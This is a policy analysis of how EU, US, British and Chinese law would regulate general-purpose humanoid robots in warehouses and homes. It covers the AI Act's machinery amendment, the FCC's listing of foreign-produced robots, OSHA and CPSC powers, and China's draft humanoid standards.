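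The narrow reading is probably the better interpretation of the law for a network that is fixed. But a robot's behaviour can change even when its model's weights are frozen. Apple's researchers let a robot system keep notes on its own practice, and it improved greatly with no change to the weights. A household robot that remembers its owner's corrections, or a warehouse robot that records which grips failed, adapts in the same way. A maker that wants to stay outside Part A should have to show that the whole safety system, including its memory, stays the same.

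The Commission's new guide was meant to help, but IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the group writing it had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions or finished the explanations on autonomous mobile machines. The guide will not be binding, so a court could read the word differently.

### From the AI Act to machinery law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. One way for a system to qualify as high-risk is to meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product.

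The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but not to products covered by the laws in Section B. Motor vehicles and civil aviation were in Section B from the start, so driverless cars and drones are approved under vehicle and aviation legislation.

Machinery was originally in Section A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to Section B before the high-risk duties for products had taken effect. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after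 sale and reporting serious incidents.

The EU has committed more firmly to AI rules for machinery than for vehicles or aircraft. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, but the aviation provisions set no deadline for those rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
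| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses on a separate list, such as monitoring employees |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in Section A products; deadline for the equivalent machinery rules |

From January 2027 to August 2028, AI in machinery will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not to the equivalents of the AI Act's duties. Machinery would have had the same gap if it had stayed in Section A, because the 2026 amendment also gave Section A products until August 2028. If the Commission missed its deadline for the delegated acts, the duties for Section A products such as toys and lifts would still start on time, while those for machinery would have to wait for the acts.

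Some parts of the AI Act can still apply to the warehouse robot. If the employer uses the robot's cameras to evaluate staff performance, that use is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, however the robot is classified as a machine. Member states may also set up schemes for testing AI-enabled machinery in real conditions before sale, under a plan the developer agrees with the authorities.

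If the household robot is an appliance with Wi-Fi, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive instead. That directive is still in Section A, so the high-risk duties could apply to the robot directly, but they probably won't. Under the 2026 amendment, a third-party assessment doesn't count towards high-risk classification if a product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Those are the kinds of risk for which the directive may require a third-party assessment. A robot that hands hot drinks to children could therefore avoid the high-risk class, because the only third-party assessment it might need concerns its radio.

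### Two meanings of "safety component"

The amendment also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act. It covers only components that are intended for a safety function, endanger people if they fail, and are sold separately. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a heavy arm near people is likely to be a safety component under the AI Act, because a bad enough error could injure someone, but it usually isn't one under the Machinery Regulation.

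The AI Act's wider definition has a limited effect, because an AI system is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. For a humanoid, that again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The table shows how the rules would apply to four parts of the warehouse robot, considering each part on its own and assuming that the robot's maker builds all four.

| Part | Notified body needed? | Safety component under the AI Act? | AI duties by August 2028? |
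|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit in ordinary code | No | No, because it is not AI | No |
| Person detector that keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person detector with frozen weights | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Frozen VLA that no protective measure relies on | No | Probably | Probably not |

The last row is the most troubling, because errors such as holding a hot pan by the wrong part arise in the VLA. A maker that treats the VLA as an ordinary working part can put it on the market without outside examination and, most likely, without the duties that the delegated acts will add. If the same robot also contains a detector that keeps learning, the robot needs a notified body, and the VLA arguably becomes high-risk too. However, the notified bodies advise assessing only the embedded system, which suggests that the VLA does not.

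### Double assessment and the people beside the robot

Manufacturers' main argument for moving machinery to Section B was that two laws would otherwise regulate the same part. *EUROGIP's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 (2026)*, from the French occupational-risk organisation, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. A manufacturer might have had to assess the system under the AI Act, then assess the complete machine containing it under the Machinery Regulation. One law now contains the technical requirements for both the system and the machine. The standards for high-risk AI were also late, so firms would have had to prepare for duties without knowing how to show compliance.

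The duplication was real, but "double assessment" overstates it, because a firm would mostly have faced one assessment against two sets of requirements. Before the amendment, the notified bodies had agreed that a body designated for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. The AI Act also let manufacturers build its risk and quality management requirements into the systems they already had. Being assessed against both sets of requirements still costs money, especially for small companies, which make up about 98% of the machinery sector.

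The objection on workers' behalf is that Parliament and the Council had already enacted the protections, while the new version depends on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP accepts that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but notes that the effect will depend on what those acts contain.

The list of provisions that the acts must reflect covers the duties of manufacturers but leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. One of these requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Commission could hardly add this duty by delegated act, because the annex it may amend deals with the design and construction of machines.

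Supporters of the move can reply that EU workplace law already requires employers to assess the risks of their equipment and to consult workers when they introduce new technology. That is a good answer for warehouses, which have an employer and often a works council. Workplace law does not protect a family using a robot at home, although a duty to inform workers would not have helped them either. Supporters can also fairly say that machinery specialists know more about crushed hands than general AI regulators do. How strong their case is will depend on whether those specialists write requirements for a robot's bad judgement as well as for crushing.

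The list also omits a rule that protects robot makers themselves. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The delegated acts do not have to include this rule, so a small robot maker that buys its VLA from a large AI company may have to negotiate for test results that the Act would have entitled it to.

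### Is a VLA a general-purpose AI model?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which could partly make up for the missing right to information. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also, for example, test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

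The Act's definition covers a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. A VLA that folds laundry, packs boxes and works in several robot bodies arguably meets that definition.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a more concrete test. A model is likely to be general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ operations, which is over the threshold.

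The second half of the test is hard to apply to a VLA because its output is movement. The planning model in a two-model system writes its plans in words, so it passes if it is large enough. Some VLAs can still produce text because their developers started from a language model. A VLA that produces only motor commands fails the test as written. However, the test is only indicative, and the Act's definition does not mention language. Excluding such a model would be hard to justify if it can do hundreds of physical jobs, but its developer could rely on the guidelines until the Commission objects.

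Many VLA developers would have few duties even if the Commission did disagree. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose a robotics company trains the 7-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens of robot data. This takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 1% of the original amount. Only the language model's developer would then have a provider's duties, even though the robotics company's training determines how the robot handles objects such as knives.

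The duties on general-purpose models would in any case lead mainly to documents rather than physical tests. The warehouse robot's maker might learn from these documents what data its supplier used and where the model performs badly, which would help with the risk assessment. But the duties would not require anyone to check whether the model can safely control a particular robot body.

Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office normally supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, but not systems related to products covered by Annex I. If a company builds a humanoid robot around its own general-purpose model, the Commission supervises the model and national authorities supervise the robot.

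### Consumer safety and cybersecurity

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks from consumer products that more specific EU law does not address. It is likely to matter most for household robots. Manufacturers may sell only safe products, and they must analyse the risks and report serious accidents. When they assess safety, they must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature requires it. In principle, the regulation therefore covers a robot's bad judgement, whether or not its model counts as self-evolving. But it requires no independent check before sale and specifies no safety test, so an authority is likely to act only after something has gone wrong.

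The Cyber Resilience Act applies to both robots because it covers nearly all products that connect to a network or another device. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products to be secure and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

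Manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. At the April 2026 meeting, the Commission said it did not foresee a delay. The warehouse robot will therefore need protection against dangerous tampering from January 2027, almost 11 months before the Act's general security rules apply to the kitchen robot.

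## Which US and UK rules apply to a general-purpose robot?

In the United States, a company could sell the warehouse and household humanoids without preparing the safety file that EU machinery law requires. No federal agency approves ground robots for safety before sale, except medical devices such as surgical robots. The strongest federal control on ground robots so far, dating from July 2026, concerns national security and depends on where a manufacturer builds its robots and buys the parts. Great Britain requires a safety file under machinery rules from 2008, while Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law.

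### Robots in American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than robot makers. According to its *Robotics* web page, it has no specific standards for robots, so inspectors rely on general rules. Employers must guard dangerous moving parts. They must also cut a machine's power and lock it off before anyone services it, a procedure called lockout. This is meant to prevent accidents like the one in 2019 in which a robot arm struck an employee who was troubleshooting a laser. Lockout suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid falls over without power, so the employer has to make it sit or lie down first.

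Electrical equipment used at work generally needs approval from a testing laboratory that OSHA recognises. This is the closest thing to a federal safety check before use, but it mainly covers hazards such as shock and fire.

Where no specific standard fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause of its founding statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In a contested case, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it could kill or seriously injure someone, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

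Being crushed by a robot arm is plainly a recognised hazard. OSHA would find it harder to prove that a hazard was recognised if a robot mistook a container of acid for an ordinary box, because few such accidents are on record. A warning in the robot's manual or a published standard would help OSHA's case. The general duty clause should therefore become more useful as evidence builds up, though some of that evidence will probably come from injuries.

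OSHA's technical manual also has a chapter on industrial robots, which covers risk assessment and robots that share a space with workers. The chapter is guidance rather than a rule, but the law firm Orr & Reno notes in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that OSHA may use it to support a citation under the lockout rule, the guarding rules or the general duty clause.

OSHA does not apply its rules to families who employ someone to clean or look after children in their own home. If a household robot injured a cleaner, OSHA could investigate the cleaner's employer if it was an agency, but not if it was the family.

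### Robots in American homes

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for most household products but does not approve them before sale. Federal law requires independent laboratory tests for children's products, such as a toy robot for young children, but not for a household humanoid, even if it carries hot pans near children.

The CPSC can write mandatory standards, but it must rely on a voluntary standard if one would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. Its main powers apply once a product is on sale. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if it learns that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC can then negotiate a recall, or order one after a hearing.

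Under the CPSC's rules, a product that works exactly as designed can still be defective, because the design itself may create the danger. A company therefore could not rule out a defect just by saying that its robot had worked "as intended", as engineers reportedly said of the humanoid that kicked a child in Xinjiang.

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill is an example of how this works for a heavy machine at home. In April 2021, the CPSC warned families with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill after 39 incidents, including a child's death. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to a recall less than three weeks later. In 2023, it paid a penalty of about $19 million, partly for failing to report the hazard promptly.

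The treadmill kept hurting people in the same way, by pulling them underneath, but a single flaw in robots' judgement might cause them to scald a child, trip a grandparent and give someone else the wrong pill. The CPSC would need good reports, and probably data from the robots, to recognise that these accidents had the same cause.

### What the states have done

About 20 states run their own workplace-safety programmes for private employers. These must be at least as effective as OSHA's and can be stricter, so a state could write rules for humanoids in warehouses without waiting for federal ones.

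State laws on robots mostly cover narrow matters, such as the size and speed of pavement delivery robots. Since 2020, California has required manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features, and Oregon has a similar law. California police also need approval from their local governing body before acquiring remotely operated ground robots. None of these laws requires a test of how a robot handles people or household objects.

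States may hesitate to go much further. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a state that regulated robot policies could expect a lawsuit.

### The ban on new foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio and communications equipment. Almost any robot with Wi-Fi needs FCC authorisation before import or sale, mainly to show that it will not cause harmful radio interference. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, and equipment on that list cannot receive a new authorisation. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative. It acted on a finding of unacceptable risk by an interagency group convened by the White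 House.

The listing applies to a robot that meets all of the following conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026):

- It can move around on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
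- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or perception.

The software can run on the robot or in the cloud, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights. Both humanoids would meet these conditions, as would many much simpler machines. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the FCC includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers if they fit the definition. The exclusions cover connected cars, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Drones have their own entry on the list.

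The definition of "foreign-produced" comes from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from Japan or Germany count as foreign, just as Chinese ones do. A humanoid assembled in Ohio from $20,000 worth of parts, $12,000 of them American, would be foreign-produced because the American share is only 60%.

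It is unclear whether this calculation applies to robots on general sale. Morgan Lewis notes that purchasing law generally waives the parts test for commercial off-the-shelf products, although they must still be American-made. K&L Gates, however, reports that the FCC's published answers require the parts percentage.

Models that were already authorised can stay on sale, and owners can keep using them. Under a waiver that runs until at least 1 January 2029, manufacturers may also issue software updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep the robots working. It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that enable existing robots to do new tasks. It does not cover hardware changes, so a foreign manufacturer might need further permission to fit a safer hand to an existing model.

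### Conditional approval and the drone precedent

A foreign producer can ask the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for a "conditional approval" that exempts a robot or a class of robots. It must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose its owners, suppliers and the origin of its software. It must also submit a timetable for moving production to the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the department's decisions are final, and that companies that knowingly break the terms lose their approval and can't apply again.

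The FCC had used the same method for drones. On 22 December 2025, it listed foreign-produced drones and their critical components, a move the law firm Wiley Rein calls unexpected (*In Unexpected First-of-its-Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). Unlike the robot entry, the drone entry covers components sold separately. An imported motor for a humanoid is not on the list, though it counts towards the foreign share of the finished robot. The drone entry also has more exceptions. The list that the FCC (2026) published in July exempts toy drones and, until 2028, drones that the Pentagon has cleared or that meet the Buy American test.

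Existing robots may also lose their protection eventually, judging by the FCC's treatment of drones. According to Pillsbury (2026), the FCC has proposed ending the import and marketing of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved.

### What the listing does not test

The government could cite real incidents. K&L Gates describes a vulnerability found in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live video, audio and maps of people's homes. In September 2025, a flaw in Unitree robots had allowed an attacker to take over one robot and look for others nearby.

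Supporters of the listing can argue that a laboratory test would not settle this problem, because a robot could pass a security audit and later receive a malicious update. Control of the company therefore matters, but the listing does not address it very directly either. The listing depends on where the hardware comes from, as Sidley observes, not on who trained the model or writes the updates. An American-built robot could run a foreign model and stay off the list, while a robot that an American company builds in Canada needs an exemption even if it runs American software. K&L Gates also reads the conditional approval process as a framework for manufacturing commitments rather than "a pure technical security audit".

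The listing does not address physical safety. It does not require makers to show that a robot stays upright, limits its force or recognises that a pan is hot. A German humanoid would need an exemption even if it had passed every relevant European test. An American one could go on sale without passing any of those tests, once its maker had the usual radio authorisation.

### Robot bills in Congress

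Section 163 of the annual defence bill, one of two proposals in Congress called the GUARD Act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by "foreign adversaries", including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that the ban would also cover leasing and operating them. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 22 July 2026. The ban would not apply to private buyers.

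The other is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, which went to a House committee. Security agencies would review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries, and the FCC would list those that pose unacceptable risks, according to *GUARD Act Endorsements* (House Select Committee on China). The FCC's July listing already bars new models from every foreign country, which makes much of the bill redundant. The defence bill still includes part of the idea. It would require the Pentagon to begin deciding whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide, according to *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

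The defence bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House text with a Senate committee's version. According to the radio station WFMD, a Senate bill would bar all federal agencies, not just the Pentagon, from buying or operating ground robots from companies tied to foreign adversaries.

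These bills are about espionage, sabotage and dependence on Chinese suppliers. None would set a physical safety test or give an agency the power to approve robots. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise treats robotics mainly as an industry the United States should build up. Driverless cars have a federal plan for testing their behaviour, but these measures include no such plan for general-purpose robots.

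### Two sets of machinery rules in Great Britain

The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 (UK Government, *2008 No. 1597*, 2008) are the main machinery law in England, Scotland and Wales. They put the EU's old Machinery Directive into British law, so the procedure is much like the European one, except that the manufacturer can attach either the British UKCA mark or the EU's CE mark. A humanoid's manufacturer can do the whole assessment without an outside body.

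The 2008 regulations already require a machine to be stable, and errors in its control logic must not create danger. But they have no specific rules for machines that learn. They also exclude household appliances, so it is as unclear in Britain as in the EU whether a humanoid for housework counts as machinery.

Britain accepts machines that comply with the EU's old machinery directive. Without a change in British law, machines built to the EU's new Machinery Regulation would have lost that recognition on 20 January 2027. The House of Commons approved the change on 8 July 2026 (Hansard, *Division 52*, 2026). From January 2027, *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (UK Government, 2026) will treat a machine that meets the new EU requirements as meeting the British ones.

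In a consultation, 45 of 48 respondents supported continued recognition of EU requirements and one opposed it, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026). Companies expected to save money by avoiding a second assessment and separate labels.

However, manufacturers can still choose the older British rules, from 2008, instead of the EU route. Suppose the warehouse humanoid slows down when a person approaches, using a detector that keeps learning on the job. Under the EU rules, a notified body has to examine the detector. If the manufacturer sells the robot only in Great Britain, it can use the 2008 rules and assess the detector itself. It also avoids the EU rule that a self-evolving machine must stay within a defined task and movement space.

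The government expects few companies to do this, because most machinery firms also sell in the EU. It also plans to bring the British regulations into line with the EU's. The manufacturers' organisation Make UK (2026) reported that the changes should take effect from 2027, but in its memorandum the government promises them only "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

### British workplaces and homes

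The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the machinery rules for equipment used at work and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and other people as far as is reasonably practicable. Further regulations require employers to choose suitable equipment, maintain it and train the people who use it. A warehouse that bought a humanoid to carry cardboard boxes would have to check that it was suitable for carrying acid before using it for that, even if the robot had a valid CE mark.

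The 1974 Act also places duties on those who design, make, import or supply equipment for work. They must make it safe as far as is reasonably practicable and carry out any necessary testing. The HSE can therefore pursue a robot's manufacturer as well as the warehouse, whereas OSHA generally can't pursue the manufacturer.

For robots used at home, the UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 apply where more specific laws do not. Producers may supply only products that are safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. They must notify the authorities if they learn that a product is dangerous, and local trading standards officers can order a recall. The regulations could therefore apply to a robot that gives a child a knife, but unlike the newer EU regulation, they do not require manufacturers to consider how a product learns. A separate law on connected consumer products has banned universal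 default passwords since April 2024 and requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates.

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets UK ministers change product-safety requirements by regulation, without a new Act. Procedure Browser's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*, a parliamentary record, listed only one instrument under the Act in June 2026, the one on machinery. A wider consultation on product safety, which included questions about AI-enabled products, closed on 23 June, and the government was still analysing the responses in August.

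### Why Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law

The UK and the EU agreed that many EU rules on goods would continue to apply in Northern Ireland after Brexit, to keep its land border with the Republic of Ireland free of customs checks. The arrangement, now called the Windsor Framework, covers machinery law, so the new EU regulation will apply directly in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027. Northern Ireland's own Health and Safety Executive will enforce it for machines at work, and district councils for consumer machines.

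A company selling the humanoid with the self-learning detector in Belfast will therefore need a notified body, even though it could choose the older rules in Liverpool. Goods that qualify as Northern Irish can also go on sale in Great Britain without further approval.

The AI requirements that the European Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 will apply in Northern Ireland, but the AI Act does not. The EU has told the UK it thinks the Act should apply there, and the UK has not decided, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The UK government expects the added requirements to affect relatively few machines at first.

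### Before the sale and after the injury

| | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before a robot starts work | The employer applies OSHA's general rules | The manufacturer assesses and declares safety; the employer checks that the robot suits the job |
| Before a household robot goes on sale | The FCC checks radio emissions and origin | The manufacturer must ensure that it is safe |
| After an injury at work | OSHA can fine the employer | The HSE can act against the employer or the supplier |
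| After an injury at home | The CPSC can seek a recall | Trading standards can order a recall |

Neither the US nor the UK normally has an independent examiner assess how a general-purpose robot makes decisions before it is sold. UK law does more than US law to make the manufacturer assess this, but the manufacturer may do it badly, and the authorities may not find out until they ask for the technical file.

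Regulators in both countries can also act before anyone gets hurt if they hear of the danger. An HSE inspector who believes a robot poses a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that stops its use immediately. OSHA can inspect the warehouse and issue a citation, but if the employer refuses to stop using the robot, OSHA has to ask a federal court for an order.

The missing safety file could also slow an American investigation. If the warehouse humanoid dropped a container of acid, the HSE could ask the manufacturer for its risk assessment and check whether the assessment covered dangerous liquids. OSHA could demand the employer's records, but the manufacturer may never have written an assessment, because no federal law required one.

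## Which Chinese rules apply to a general-purpose robot?

Of the four governments, only China's is writing safety rules specifically for humanoid robots. Most of these rules are technical standards, and as of December 2026 no humanoid standard is both mandatory and in force. A company could therefore sell the household and warehouse humanoids in China today under general laws on product safety, data and cybersecurity. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to export some legged robots and much of their software.

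### Recommended and mandatory standards

In China, a national standard can itself be binding, whereas in the EU following a standard is usually a way to show compliance with a law. China's Standardization Law allows mandatory national standards, marked GB, for purposes such as health, safety and national security. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails one. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Industry and local standards are normally voluntary too.

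The Standardization Administration of China decides which national standards to write. It assigns the mandatory ones to ministries, which organise the drafting, public comment and technical review. Its notice *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) assigned 29 such projects, including a standard on the basic safety of AI agents, which could become relevant to robots that plan their own tasks.

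A mandatory standard sets what a product must achieve, but does not by itself require an outside body to check that the product complies. The government normally imposes that requirement by adding the product to its compulsory certification list. Otherwise, the manufacturer self-certifies.

### The plan for humanoids

On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a "standard system" for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. SESEC, the office that represents European standards bodies in China, reports in *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that more than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part. The system is a plan for writing standards in six areas: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines and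 systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

The computing area includes specifications for what Xinhua Silk Road calls a robot's "brain and cerebellum". Chinese engineers use "brain" for the model that interprets a scene and plans, and "cerebellum" for the software that coordinates movement. The plan therefore covers the learned model as well as the body, at least in principle.

The system creates no duties for manufacturers. Liu also points out that it does not set up regular reporting on where robots work or how they affect jobs. In August, MIIT published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including a method for grading what humanoids can do, and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

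### What the first six standards measure

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots apply from 1 April 2027, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). All six are recommended, not mandatory, according to RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a platform for testing robots in simulation.

E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, explained some of the figures in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A humanoid must update its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least once every 20 milliseconds. When it picks up objects with one arm, it must succeed at least 90% of the time if they are rigid and at least 85% if they are soft or fragile. It must extract and combine information for its decisions with at least 95%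 accuracy. E Lei describes these figures as minimum requirements.

The standards also include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. The standard containing this recommendation is voluntary, although the newspaper calls the limit a safety "red line".

These requirements test the learned part of a robot, while EU machinery law may leave that testing to the manufacturer when the model's weights are frozen. But they don't test whether the robot can tell when it shouldn't do a job. A robot that reliably picks up a bottle would pass the gripping test even if it would also hand bleach to a toddler. The 90% threshold is also too low for a robot that carries hot soup.

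The simulation platform gives every company the same scenes and rules, so buyers can compare the results. But developers can train for any fixed test, so a good score may not carry over to unfamiliar homes.

### Nine proposed mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026, the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists their subjects:

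- electrical safety
- mechanical safety
- chargers
- electromagnetic compatibility
- cryptography
- sensitive personal data
- data recording
- management of the whole machine
- ethical design

None of these nine standards is in force or has a finished draft. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) asks for comments on projects to write them. If the projects go ahead, the standards still have to go through drafting, another consultation and a technical review. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced the start of work on the first six standards in April 2025, two years before they apply. At that pace, the nine would take effect around the beginning of 2029, though the ministry may treat mandatory standards as more urgent.

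The ethical design standard is the one with the most public detail. According to Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the ministry is concerned about humanoids in close contact with people, such as in elderly care and childcare. It plans the following duties:

- **Disclosure.** The robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on.
- **Intimate contact.** The user must actively confirm before the robot makes intimate physical contact.
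- **Emotional mode.** The user must be able to turn this mode off with one touch. The robot must limit "excessive" emotional companionship and may not encourage dependence.
- **Data.** The robot needs informed consent, must protect private situations automatically and must encrypt biometric data. Stored data must go within a time limit, and scrapping the robot must destroy its data irreversibly.
- **Identity.** Each robot must have a unique code that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace who is responsible for an incident.

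An inspector could check the switch and the code in minutes. Checking whether a robot encourages dependence is much harder, because it means reviewing the model's output and the robot's actions over weeks with a particular person. The drafters will also have to decide what counts as intimate contact. If it includes washing a patient, a care robot may need confirmation from someone with dementia who can't reliably give it. The deletion rules will have to fit with the separate standard on data recording, since an investigator may need old video to find out why a robot dropped somebody.

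Stan reports that the humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their robots can do, but they also have an interest in how strictly the standard defines "excessive" companionship.

The Ministry of Science and Technology issued its own ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for visible markings that identify robots as such, and a way for people to suspend a robot's work or take over. Under the guidelines, robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should not manipulate users emotionally. The guidelines partly overlap with the planned standard but lack its legal force.

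### Identity codes and city programmes

Part of the planned system is already in voluntary use. In June 2026, MIIT's committee launched a platform and a standard for managing humanoids from production to recycling. Every robot gets a 29-character identity code, and manufacturers are to register all humanoids sold or used in China. A repairer who replaces a key part must be authorised, link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports that the platform had already issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

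Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo are among the cities that agreed to promote the scheme. The standard is strictly worded, but it is not a mandatory national standard, so a company does not break the law merely by staying out of the scheme. The proposed mandatory standards could change that, because they include a unique code and management of the whole machine.

Cities otherwise do more to attract robots than to restrict them. Hangzhou has had a local regulation on embodied-AI robots since May 2025, but its stated purpose is to promote the industry. In Shanghai, industry and legal bodies published non-binding governance guidelines for humanoids in 2024. The Chongqing Commission of Economy and Information Technology's *关于征集具身智能方向第三批“揭榜挂帅”项目需求的通知* (2026) invites proposals for places to use robots, including elderly care, schools, medical services, and dirty or dangerous work, but it sets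 no safety test for these uses.

### The laws that already bind a robot

The most general safety duty comes from the Product Quality Law. Where no relevant standard exists, a product that could endanger people must still meet basic requirements for protecting health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't defend a dangerous humanoid on the grounds that the humanoid standards are unfinished. But the law doesn't specify how to show that a robot's control policy is safe, and authorities might not investigate until after an accident. Separate product liability rules govern compensation. In the warehouse, the employer has duties under the Work Safety Law, including training workers and telling them about hazards.

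Data law is more specific. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company to have a lawful basis, often consent, for handling personal data. It requires stronger protection for sensitive data, such as faces used for recognition, health information and any personal data about a child under 14. A parent or guardian must consent for the child. The law exempts people who handle data for their own household affairs, so if the household humanoid sends video of a visiting child to its maker's servers, the duties fall on the maker, not the family.

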